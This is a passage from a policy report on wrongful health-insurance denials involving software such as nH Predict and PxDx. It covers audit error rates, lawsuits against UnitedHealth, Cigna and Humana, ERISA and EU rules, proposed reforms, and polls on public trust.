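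Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these false denials within three months. They reversed every denial in the sample that someone appealed, so the main obstacle to reversal was that most people didn't appeal.

In 2019, patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. These figures don't show how many unappealed denials were wrong, so the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from roughly 6 to 99 percent. The audit's estimate is near the bottom of that range. Applying the 80 percent overturn rate to all denials would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

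The audit's method may have somewhat underestimated how often denials are wrong. One physician could confirm that a service was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree that a denied service was necessary. The reviewers also relied on the insurers' files, so they could have missed a wrongful denial if the patient's file left out an important fact.

Some of the disagreements, however, were about the rules. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had given the patient a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, but CMS officials said that insurers could add their own evidence-based criteria if these did not contradict Medicare's. A later federal rule, which applies to coverage since 2024, forbids Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so a denial like this should be harder to defend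 today.

The same audit estimated that 18.1 percent of refusals to pay for care already given were wrong. This estimate is less precise, with an interval of 11.7 to 26.8 percent. Simple programming mistakes caused some of the wrong refusals. One insurer's system failed to send certain bills to staff for checking and treated an in-network physical therapist as out-of-network. The insurer found the error only because HHS OIG asked for the file, and said the error might have affected 163 other bills.

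The 13 percent estimate is the best available, but it is seven years old and covers all services together. The sample was too small to give a separate figure for nursing facilities.

### The "90 percent error rate"

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knew of a "90% error rate" in nH Predict, the naviHealth program that forecasts how long patients will need care. That figure is the share of appeals that patients won, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

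This establishes little about how often denials are wrong, because few patients appeal. The lawsuit puts the share of policyholders who appeal at only 0.2 percent, as The Hospitalist reported. If patients appealed 0.2 percent of denials and won 90 percent of those appeals, they would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. The other 9,980 denials could all be right or all wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The true appeal rate is probably much higher, since patients appealed 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, but the range would still be very wide.

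A denial can be reversed even when the program's forecast was accurate. If nH Predict projects 17 days of care, the patient needs 18, and a physician ends coverage on day 10, the physician's decision is wrong even though the forecast was off by only one day. Measuring the program's error rate would require comparing the days it projected with the days patients needed.

The lawsuit's figure is still concerning. If it is accurate, many of the patients who appealed were entitled to more care, and some of those who didn't appeal probably were too.

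### NaviHealth's 97 percent overturn rate

A newer figure seems to confirm the lawsuit's claim. HHS OIG reported that insurers reversed 97 percent of the nursing-facility denials that naviHealth issued in June 2024 and patients appealed. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, blamed the frequent errors on the company's "algorithm or AI tools."

The data don't support that conclusion. They concern requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023. If so, staff made the decisions behind the 97 percent figure without the program, more than a year after that change. Even if the company's account is wrong, the figure doesn't separate the program's influence from the staff's. It is also barely higher than the 95 percent for all insurers and contractors together.

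NaviHealth denied a larger share of requests than insurers' own reviewers or other contractors did, which is better evidence that it was strict. Some of the gap could reflect which patients it reviewed, because insurers and contractors denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 percent from everyone else. But two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) note that naviHealth denied nursing-home residents nearly 50 percent more often than other insurers did, so the mix of patients is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

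HHS OIG counted only the initial request for coverage, so its data also leave out decisions to end a stay. LeadingAge says facilities submit two to four further requests during an average stay to keep coverage going.

### Why the data can't isolate AI

None of these datasets records whether software influenced a denial. Medicare Advantage insurers have reported totals for each government contract, and each total may combine several plans and thousands of services. New York's data identify the insurer but not how it made the decision. HHS OIG's breakdown by contractor comes closest, but one contractor may use nurses, physicians and several programs on the same request.

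A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. These figures could understate AI's role in denials. An insurer that lets its software approve requests but not deny them could report that AI denied nobody, even if the software had chosen which patients faced closer review.

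Reports on individual requests would be more useful. For each request, the insurer would record the service, the contractor, the program and its version, the program's output, whether the reviewer saw that output, the decision and the result of any appeal. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the service and contractor. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It is running a voluntary pilot with more detailed data and intends to make the reporting compulsory from 2027, but KFF expects the results to take several years.

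Even with perfect records, a simple comparison of error rates between AI-assisted denials and other denials would not be fair. If software approves the easy requests, the denials that follow come from a harder group. Insurers may also use the software mainly for services they already consider wasteful. These differences could raise or lower the error rate among AI-assisted denials even if the software itself had no effect.

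### Studies that could measure the software's effect

An insurer could test a program before it affects anyone by running it in shadow mode, where the program processes live requests but staff decide as usual without seeing its output. Independent physicians then examine a random sample of cases, weighted toward those where the program and the staff disagreed. This would show how often each was right. It would not show how staff behave once they can see the program's advice, and automation bias could make the program and staff together less accurate than their separate results suggest.

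The insurer could measure that by introducing the program in stages, starting with randomly chosen offices. The offices still waiting would serve as a comparison, as sub-districts in Jharkhand did for fingerprint checks. If the insurer instead started with its most troubled office, it might credit the software with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Each office would also need its own reviewers, because staff who moved between offices would bring new habits with them.

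The study should count false denials per 1,000 requests as well as the share of denials that are wrong, because that share can fall while more patients are wrongly denied. Suppose an office denies 100 of 1,000 requests and 20 percent of those denials are wrong, which is 20 patients. With the software, it denies 150 of 1,000 requests and 16 percent of those denials are wrong, which is 24 patients.

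To count false denials, independent physicians would need to re-review a random sample from each group of offices. They shouldn't know what the insurer decided or whether it used software, and they should be able to phone the hospital about missing facts. If 13 percent of denials were wrong in one group and 18 percent in the other, a study would need roughly 800 denials from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per case, one physician could review all of these roughly 1,600 denials in less than a year, which a company that issues hundreds of thousands of denials a year could easily afford.

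The reviewers should also examine some approvals, because a program could reduce false denials by approving everyone. Insurers reasonably argue that false approvals are common in this kind of care. AHIP cites an HHS OIG estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary (InsuranceNewsNet, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*).

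### Health after a denial or delay

In all three markets that KFF examined for 2025, the median standard request got a first answer in about a day. Patients who appeal wait much longer. Nursing-facility appeals took six days on average in June 2024, and 17 percent took at least ten. These patients are usually in hospital, where a longer stay raises their risk of infection. Starting rehabilitation later may also leave them needing more care.

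According to the senators' letter, a 2026 systematic review by Jacob Murphy and colleagues in the *American Journal of Medicine* found that delays from prior authorization were "associated with measurable patient harm". This association could exaggerate or hide the harm that delays cause, because patients who face delays may differ from those who don't. For example, insurers tend to require approval for expensive treatments, and patients who need those may be sicker to begin with.

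One case from the 2019 sample shows how a denial could harm a patient. An insurer denied a woman with endometrial cancer a CT scan that her doctors needed to find out how far the cancer had spread and choose a treatment. It took her doctor five weeks to get the denial reversed. HHS OIG didn't follow her afterwards, so it is unknown whether the delay changed the outcome.

Denying care that patients don't need should do them little harm, as the study of Medicare's ambulance rides suggests, and may prevent some harm. The average harm across all denials could therefore be near zero even if false denials were seriously harmful, because it would combine cases like the ambulance rides with cases like the cancer scan.

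One in five privately insured adults said their insurer had denied care that their doctor recommended, according to a Commonwealth Fund survey cited by AJMC (2026). But a survey can't show how healthy those people would have been if their insurer had approved the care.

Differences between reviewers could help show whether denials harm patients. Suppose an insurer assigns requests to whichever physician is free, and one physician denies 10 percent while another denies 20 percent. Their patients should be about equally sick on average, so if the second physician's patients later have more emergency admissions, the extra denials are the likely cause. Insurers already have most of the data for this study, because they know which physician reviewed each request and they pay the hospital bills that follow.

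## Who answers for a wrongful denial in law

An audit can show that a denial was wrong without settling who must pay for the harm. In US health insurance, that depends heavily on where the patient got her coverage. An insurer may have to pay for the care it wrongly refused, but often nobody has to pay for the harm the patient suffered from going without it.

### How responsibility gets passed along

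Suppose the woman with the broken hip loses her nursing-facility coverage on day 17, goes home too early, and falls and breaks the other hip. Everyone involved in the denial may have a truthful defense. The software's developer can say it sold only a forecast. The vendor that ran the software can say it applied the insurer's criteria. The insurer can say a licensed physician decided, and the physician can say he relied on the file and guidelines the insurer gave him.

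UnitedHealth and Humana argued in court that patients challenging their Medicare Advantage denials should have sued the US health secretary instead. Two federal judges rejected this argument because patients can sue private companies that provide Medicare benefits on the government's behalf.

The insurer is usually the easiest to hold responsible. Under Medicare's rules, a Medicare Advantage company remains responsible for what its contractors do, so hiring a vendor doesn't transfer its duties. The company may be able to recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it.

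Suing the physician for malpractice is difficult, because courts usually require a doctor-patient relationship and he has never met the patient. A state medical board might discipline him. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state's board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery. But discipline would not compensate the patient, and it could put most of the blame on someone whose employer gave him three minutes per case.

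### SafeRent and the liability of vendors

A tenant-screening case shows how a vendor can become liable. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. The management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions and told her it accepted no appeals and could not override the result. She and other applicants sued SafeRent, alleging that its score discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored the rent that vouchers would cover.

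SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and did not decide who got an apartment. In 2023 a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed anyway, because the law does not apply only to landlords. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

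The judge's reasoning resembles the EU ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores. A vendor can't easily claim that it only supplies information if its customers nearly always follow its score. However, the settlement did not decide whether SafeRent had broken the law, and the case depended on a statute against housing discrimination. A patient whose denial was wrong but not discriminatory would need another legal basis to sue the vendor.

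### UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians decide

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the lawsuit over nH Predict, is against the insurer and its subsidiary naviHealth. UnitedHealth asked Judge John Tunheim to dismiss it. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would then be entitled to a legal remedy.

Medicare patients must normally finish the government's appeals process before suing. None of the plaintiffs had, but Judge Tunheim excused them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages. If so, almost nobody could get the final decision needed to sue.

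Most of the case failed because the Medicare Act overrides state law on matters that its own standards for private plans already cover. Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims, including claims that UnitedHealth acted in bad faith and used unfair practices. To decide those claims, the court would have had to judge whether UnitedHealth's way of making coverage decisions was reasonable, which federal rules already regulate.

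The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding how much care Medicare should have covered.

The contract claims are a narrow basis for accountability. UnitedHealth could change next year's documents to say that physicians may rely on predictive software, and the same conduct might no longer break a promise. Federal rules would still require an individual assessment, but patients would depend mainly on CMS to enforce them. The claims also concern who made the decision, not whether it was correct, so UnitedHealth would have kept its promise even if a physician had carelessly ended a patient's coverage without any software.

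### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, she then told the company to produce much of what the plaintiffs had requested:

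- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, along with the names of the people who developed it
- documents on any savings UnitedHealth expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth
- performance, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care
- records of oversight by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and of government investigations into its use of AI in post-acute care

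Some of these records must go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the program. The plaintiffs can therefore look for changes in how managers trained and rewarded staff.

Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to hand over nH Predict's source code, or the data, rules and medical guidelines it is based on, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs can probably manage without the code, since the disciplinary records would be much better evidence of whether managers enforced the projections. But the program's accuracy will be harder to test without the underlying data, so the case could end with nH Predict's error rate still unknown.

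The case has since moved slowly. In August the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The defence, known as the filed-rate doctrine, stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. It could prevent members from recovering part of their premiums. Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

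Delay is particularly harmful to plaintiffs of this age. In February 2025, Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry and William Hull were suing in their own names. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that September, names their estates or executors instead.

### Cigna and the doctor who "pushes the button"

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, a system that Cigna's doctors allegedly used to reject medical bills in batches. The plaintiffs belong to employer plans, so the case falls mainly under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which requires a company that runs such a plan to follow the plan's terms and act in members' interests.

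The plan terms promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because medical directors used PxDx to make the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's interpretation would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this contradicted the plan's plain language. He also doubted that doctors could supervise an algorithm in 1.2 seconds per claim.

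Other courts may find this reasoning useful because it treats a nominal human review as no review. But Drozd was assuming the plaintiffs' account was true. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA.

Cigna's medical officer stated that patients receive a separate letter when PxDx leads to a denial, and that lead plaintiff Suzanne Kisting-Leung and two others had received none. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd accepted that PxDx had not reviewed Kisting-Leung's ultrasound claim, and the three could not continue with their claims about the software. All six plaintiffs also lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions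 Allowed to Proceed*.

According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the same filing, both sides proposed a schedule under which the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and arguments on that request would end in March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

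### The Humana ruling

Humana also used nH Predict, and its members brought a similar case. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let four of their eight claims proceed in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). Two were the same contract claims that Tunheim allowed. The other two alleged that Humana had unjustly kept the members' premiums and had committed fraud by not telling them about the software. In one passage, the court wrote that the Medicare Act bars the unjust-enrichment claim, but its reasoning and final order both allow it.

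The Kentucky court treated most of the case as a complaint about the product members had bought. Members say they paid for individual assessments by medical professionals and got something worse. They can try to prove this without showing that any particular denial was wrong.

This makes the case easier to bring but could leave the worst-affected families with very little. If a jury decided that members would have paid $10 a month less had they known about the software, a class of a million members would recover $120 million for one year. That might well deter Humana, but each member would get only $120. Some plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case paid as much as $70,000 for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

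One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says Humana denied the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. If so, refunding part of her premium would do little to address the repeated denials.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth, Cigna or Humana did what the plaintiffs allege:

| | Claims that survived | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract and of good faith | Expert evidence, autumn 2026 |
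| Cigna | Breach of duty under ERISA, and unfair competition under California law | Request to represent a class due in autumn 2026, with trial set for November 2027 |
| Humana | Breach of contract and of good faith, unjust enrichment, fraud | Humana given more time to answer the complaint, August 2025 |

### Why employer plans escape most state rules

Congress passed ERISA in 1974 partly so that a company with workers in many states could run one benefit plan under one set of rules. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. However, a state may not treat a self-funded plan as an insurer.

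Two neighbours in California could therefore have the same insurer's name on their cards and the same software reviewing their requests, but different rights. California's rules on AI in coverage decisions apply if a neighbour's employer bought an insurance policy, but generally not if the employer's plan is self-funded.

ERISA also limits what a patient can win. She can sue for the benefit the plan owed her, and the court may award legal fees or order the company to change how it handles claims. But she generally can't recover punitive damages or damages for pain or lost wages. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court blocked two patients from suing under a Texas law that would have made their insurers liable for harmful coverage decisions.

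The same rule can apply even after a death. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held that ERISA barred a wrongful-death suit over an insurer's refusal to cover an asthma patient's inhaler (LexBlog, *ERISA Preempts Wrongful Death Action Based on Denial of Inhaler to Asthmatic*, 2025).

Suppose an employer plan wrongly refuses an $8,000 treatment and the patient becomes too ill to work, losing $60,000 in wages. If she sues and wins, she may get the $8,000 and her legal fees. The plan then pays little more than it originally owed, and it pays nothing if she never sues.

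Patients with other coverage have somewhat different options:

| Coverage | What a patient can usually obtain |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Coverage through the appeals process; possibly damages for breach of contract |
| Employer plan | The value of the denied benefit, sometimes legal fees, and an order to change the plan's practices |
| Plan bought individually | The value of the denied benefit and, in many states, further damages if the insurer acted in bad faith |
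| Medicaid | Restored coverage through a hearing or court order, but rarely damages from the state |

### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The federal Labor Department can enforce ERISA itself, so patients don't each have to find a lawyer. In 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for self-funded employer plans. The department alleged that UMR had refused to pay for emergency-room visits based only on diagnosis codes, and had for several years refused all claims for urine drug tests without checking whether the tests were medically necessary.

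Diagnosis codes are a bad test of whether someone needed emergency care. A man with crushing chest pain may turn out to have indigestion, but he was right to go to hospital. The legal standard is whether a sensible person with his symptoms would have thought it was an emergency, and the final diagnosis can't show that.

UMR settled for about $20 million, so, as with SafeRent, no court ruled on the conduct. But the department challenged the rule that UMR applied to everyone, which is the right approach when bills are too small for patients to contest one by one. The department did not need to prove that UMR used sophisticated AI, since a fixed rule can produce bulk denials just as well.

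Public enforcement works only if an agency has enough staff and chooses to act. UMR's alleged refusals of drug tests began in 2015, eight years before the department sued.

### State inspections and the regulators' bulletin

Regulators in some states can inspect insurers' automated systems, which patients have struggled to do in court. California requires insurers' AI tools for utilization review to be open to inspection, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit and inspect automated utilization review systems at any time. An inspector could read the files for a sample of denials and compare the program's recommendations with what the reviewers did, without waiting for someone to sue.

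Most states have no statute this specific, but about half have adopted a model bulletin published in December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, with controls proportionate to the harm a mistake could do. They should also check their vendors and seek contracts that let them audit the vendors and require the vendors to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin lists documents regulators may request during an investigation.

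The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and creates few new duties. It does not set a maximum rate of false denials or require insurers to publish their rates, but it makes it harder for an insurer to tell a regulator that only the vendor knows how the software works.

State inspectors generally can't use these powers to oversee self-funded employer plans. But if an insurer uses the same program for those plans and for state-regulated policies, an inspection of the policies could uncover an error that affects both. The state could not order the insurer to repay members of the self-funded plans, though it could tell the Labor Department about the error.

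### The federal effort to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to replace many state AI laws with a single national policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft a national law that would override them. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

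An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a general override. State rules on AI in health coverage therefore remain in force unless a court has blocked them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which will probably make a broad override harder to pass.

Even a broad federal law might not override state limits on automated insurance denials. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not normally displace state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. A vaguely worded override of "AI laws" could lead to years of litigation over whether these limits count as AI law or insurance law. Congress could avoid that by naming insurance in the bill.

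Supporters of a federal override reasonably complain that state laws are inconsistent. An insurer operating in 30 states may have to follow several definitions of AI and several rules on who may refuse care. A national standard would make compliance cheaper and could also cover self-funded employer plans, which the states can't. But overriding state laws without creating federal duties would remove patients' existing protections without adding new ones.

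### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they score credit, assess eligibility for benefits and healthcare for public authorities, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The insurance category does not mention claims. A program that a private insurer uses to refuse payment for an operation may therefore not count as high-risk, although one that a public health fund uses to decide who is entitled to the operation probably would.

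Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and tell people when a system helps make decisions about those people. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess the effects on people's rights before using the listed systems. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in it. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

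These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agency could therefore keep using an old eligibility program for years after the rules take effect.

The fines go to governments, not to the people harmed. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to get. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

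A revised Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. People can claim for death, injury and damaged property without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order disclosure and presume a defect in some circumstances. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who wrongly loses a €500 benefit can't claim under it. A patient injured by a delay might have a claim, but she would still have to show that a defect in the software caused the injury, and the manufacturer could blame the reviewer.

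### Putting the burden of proof on the gatekeeper

Some reformers want the law to require an insurer or agency to justify refusing someone, with the applicant winning if it cannot. The organisation has the files, the criteria and the software's output, so it can usually show why it refused more easily than the applicant can show that the refusal was wrong.

Many employer plans now give their administrator discretion to interpret the plan's terms. Courts then generally accept any reasonable interpretation, even one they would not have chosen. Cigna lost its argument about medical directors because Judge Drozd found its interpretation unreasonable even under this standard.

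The main objection is that applicants or hospitals could win by withholding records. A sensible rule would shift the burden of proof only after the patient's doctor had sent the records the insurer reasonably asked for. Some additional false approvals would still occur, because the patient would win doubtful cases. That seems right for a nursing-facility stay, where the harm of a false denial can greatly exceed the cost of a false approval, but less clearly right for a service with a long record of fraud.

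### Logs and published error rates

Most other reforms depend on a detailed log of each request, including how long the reviewer spent on it. Storing these logs would be cheap. At a megabyte per request, a year of Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests would take up about 53 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Connecting old systems and protecting patients' privacy would cost much more.

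Organisations also have to keep logs long enough for them to be useful. The AI Act requires at least six months, but US patients in employer plans have about that long just to file a first appeal. In the Cigna case, Randall Rentsch's claim was refused in February 2018, and he sued in July 2023 after learning about PxDx from a news article. His plan set a three-year limit on lawsuits. A better minimum would be to keep logs until the deadline for suing has passed.

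Published error rates would help employers and patients choose insurers, and would help regulators decide which ones to investigate. The rates should come from independent audits, not appeals, and an audit could be cheap. If physicians charged $200 an hour and took an hour per file, reviewing 400 randomly chosen denials would cost $80,000, or about 27 cents per denial issued for an insurer that issues 300,000 a year. If 13 percent of the sampled denials were wrong, the margin of error would be roughly 3 percentage points.

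Auditors should also sample some approvals and account for differences in the services each insurer reviews.

### Penalties and automatic compensation

Fining insurers for every denial they reverse could discourage them from correcting their mistakes. In the earlier example of a $10,000 treatment, each denial saved the insurer $9,150 on average, and only 8 percent of denials ended in a reversal. The fine for each reversal would therefore have to be about $114,000 to cancel the saving, which would give the insurer a strong reason to reject internal appeals, including good ones.

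Fining insurers only when an independent reviewer reverses a denial would be better, because it would encourage them to correct mistakes before the case got that far. This still would not help patients who never appeal, so regulators could also base penalties on random audits. If an insurer had denied a service 10,000 times and 13 percent of the denials in a random sample were wrong, the regulator could fine it for an estimated 1,300 wrongful denials instead of only those in the sample. Medicare already uses samples this way to estimate how much it has overpaid doctors and hospitals.

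A fixed payment for delay could compensate patients without a lawsuit. If insurers had to pay $200 for each day a wrongly denied patient waited, they would have owed about $2.8 million for the 2,313 nursing-facility denials from June 2024 that they reversed, where the average wait was six days. Nineteen large companies could afford that, and patients would not have had to prove how the delay affected them. Someone who suffered a serious injury would need far more than the $1,200 owed for a six-day wait, so accepting the payment should not prevent her from suing where the law allows it.

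Insurers would pass some of these costs on through higher premiums. Approvals could also slow down if the rules applied equally to every use of AI, because an insurer might avoid the paperwork by switching off software that approves requests in seconds. Lawmakers can largely prevent this by attaching the expensive duties to refusals and long delays, and requiring only a basic log for instant approvals. The log is still necessary because it shows which patients the software did not approve.

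Automatic compensation would miss many people if it depended on each of them noticing the mistake. When an appeal or audit reveals a faulty rule, the organisation should have to search its records for everyone the rule affected and reopen their cases. For example, after HHS OIG's audit found one insurer's out-of-network billing error, other patients with the same problem should not have had to appeal.

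## Whether patients, doctors and claimants trust these systems

Audits, logs and penalties could make these systems more reliable without making people trust them. To be trustworthy, a system has to make few serious mistakes and correct the ones it makes, but people trust it only if they believe it will treat them properly.

People's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. UK patients who believed that the liver score maximised the years of life gained trusted a system that didn't do that. An insurer could introduce software that only approved requests, and did so accurately, but its members might still distrust it because of what they had read about nH Predict. Surveys of trust therefore can't show how often a system is wrong.

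### Polls of patients and doctors

Americans widely dislike insurers' denials, whether or not AI is involved. In July 2025, KFF (2025) polled 1,283 US adults, and 73 percent called "delays and denials of health care services by health insurance companies" a major problem. About two-thirds said the same in January 2026, when KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults. In the January poll, 34 percent of insured adults chose prior authorization as their biggest burden in getting care, apart from cost, and 19 percent chose getting appointments, the next most common answer.

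The share of people who report a denial or delay depends heavily on how the question is asked. In July, 29 percent of insured adults reported one in the past two years, and in January 47 percent did. The two-year periods mostly overlap, so a real increase can't explain much of the difference. The July figure seems to include only people who had said they needed prior authorization, while the January question was broader.

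Neither KFF poll reported a question about AI. In March 2025, YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance?* asked 1,181 insured US adults how much they trusted AI with various insurance tasks. Only 30 percent trusted it to evaluate and approve claims, while 55 percent distrusted it. Opinion on fraud detection was split almost evenly, at 41 to 42 percent. Michigan's fraud software led to false accusations against tens of thousands of people, but perhaps people expect such software to flag only others.

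Opposition is stronger when the question mentions denials. MIRS's *65% Of Michiganders Don't Want AI Used To Deny Insurance Claims* (2026) reports a June poll of 641 registered Michigan voters, 65 percent of whom strongly supported banning health insurers from using AI to deny claims. A progressive advocacy group commissioned the poll, but 58 percent of Republicans agreed. Americans are becoming warier of AI in medicine generally. In a January 2026 SSRS poll of 1,007 adults, 42 percent were open to AI in their care, down from 52 percent in 2024.

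People can object to denials and still like their own insurer. HealthDay's *Most Americans Are Happy With Health Insurance, Poll Finds* (2025) reports an NBC News poll in which 82 percent of adults were satisfied with their health insurance. Only about 24 percent had experienced a delay or denial in the past two years, so most of the satisfied adults had no recent experience of one.

Doctors deal with denials much more often. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 practising physicians, and six in ten were concerned that AI might further increase denials. Becker's ASC's *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing* dates the responses to December 2025. Lubell's *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (2025) reported almost the same result from the previous survey, in which 61 percent feared that insurers' use of unregulated AI was increasing denials. If that questionnaire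 itself used the word "unregulated", the wording would have encouraged worried answers.

Doctors usually can't see what software an insurer used, so these answers are weak evidence that AI increases denials. They have more direct experience of insurers' human reviewers and don't trust them much either. Only 24 percent said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently reviewed medical-necessity denials.

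### What benefit claimants will accept

Polls on AI in insurance or public benefits are rarer outside the United States. The closest equivalent is a British experiment in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025). The 1,462 participants considered who should decide claims for Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes that about half of them were claiming. They compared officials, who took four weeks, with hypothetical programs that were up to three weeks faster but wrongly rejected up to 20 percent more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the program).

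On average, the British participants would accept about 5 percentage points more false rejections to get decisions a week sooner. For every 100,000 people entitled to the benefit, that means wrongly refusing about 5,000 more. In a similar US experiment with 987 people, participants would accept only 2.4 points more. The British participants slightly preferred officials to a program that was exactly as fast and accurate.

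Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by nearly 6 points out of 100 in both countries. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by about 4 points, even though they earned money for accurate guesses, and knowing a claimant didn't noticeably improve their guesses. These gaps are small, but an agency that used a general poll to decide how many errors to accept would allow more than claimants want. The data are also fairly old, as both experiments date to 2022 according to an earlier version of the work, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024).

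### How much depends on winning

People rate a decision as much fairer when it goes their way. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 workers on an online job platform that an algorithm would decide whether they earned a valuable qualification, but passed or failed them at random. The workers also saw the algorithm's error rates, which were either similar for all groups or much higher for some, such as 10.7 percent for women and 2.6 percent for men.

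Failing lowered the workers' fairness ratings by about 1.0 point on a 7-point scale, while learning that the algorithm was biased lowered them by 0.4. So workers tended to rate a biased algorithm that passed them about 0.6 points higher than an unbiased one that failed them. Facts about the procedure, including whether staff considered each case, explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. But the workers read only a sentence or so about each fact, and reading about a procedure may affect people less than actually getting a hearing.

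Losing a dispute can also make people see an algorithm as fairer than a human. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, had participants imagine that either a manager or an AI system had settled their dispute with a colleague. In two experiments, losing cut the manager's fairness rating by 1.8 and 2.4 points out of 7, and the AI's by 0.9 and 1.5. Participants who won rated the two about equally, while those who lost rated the AI as fairer, apparently because they saw it as unemotional. Reminding people that AI can be biased reduced the AI's advantage.

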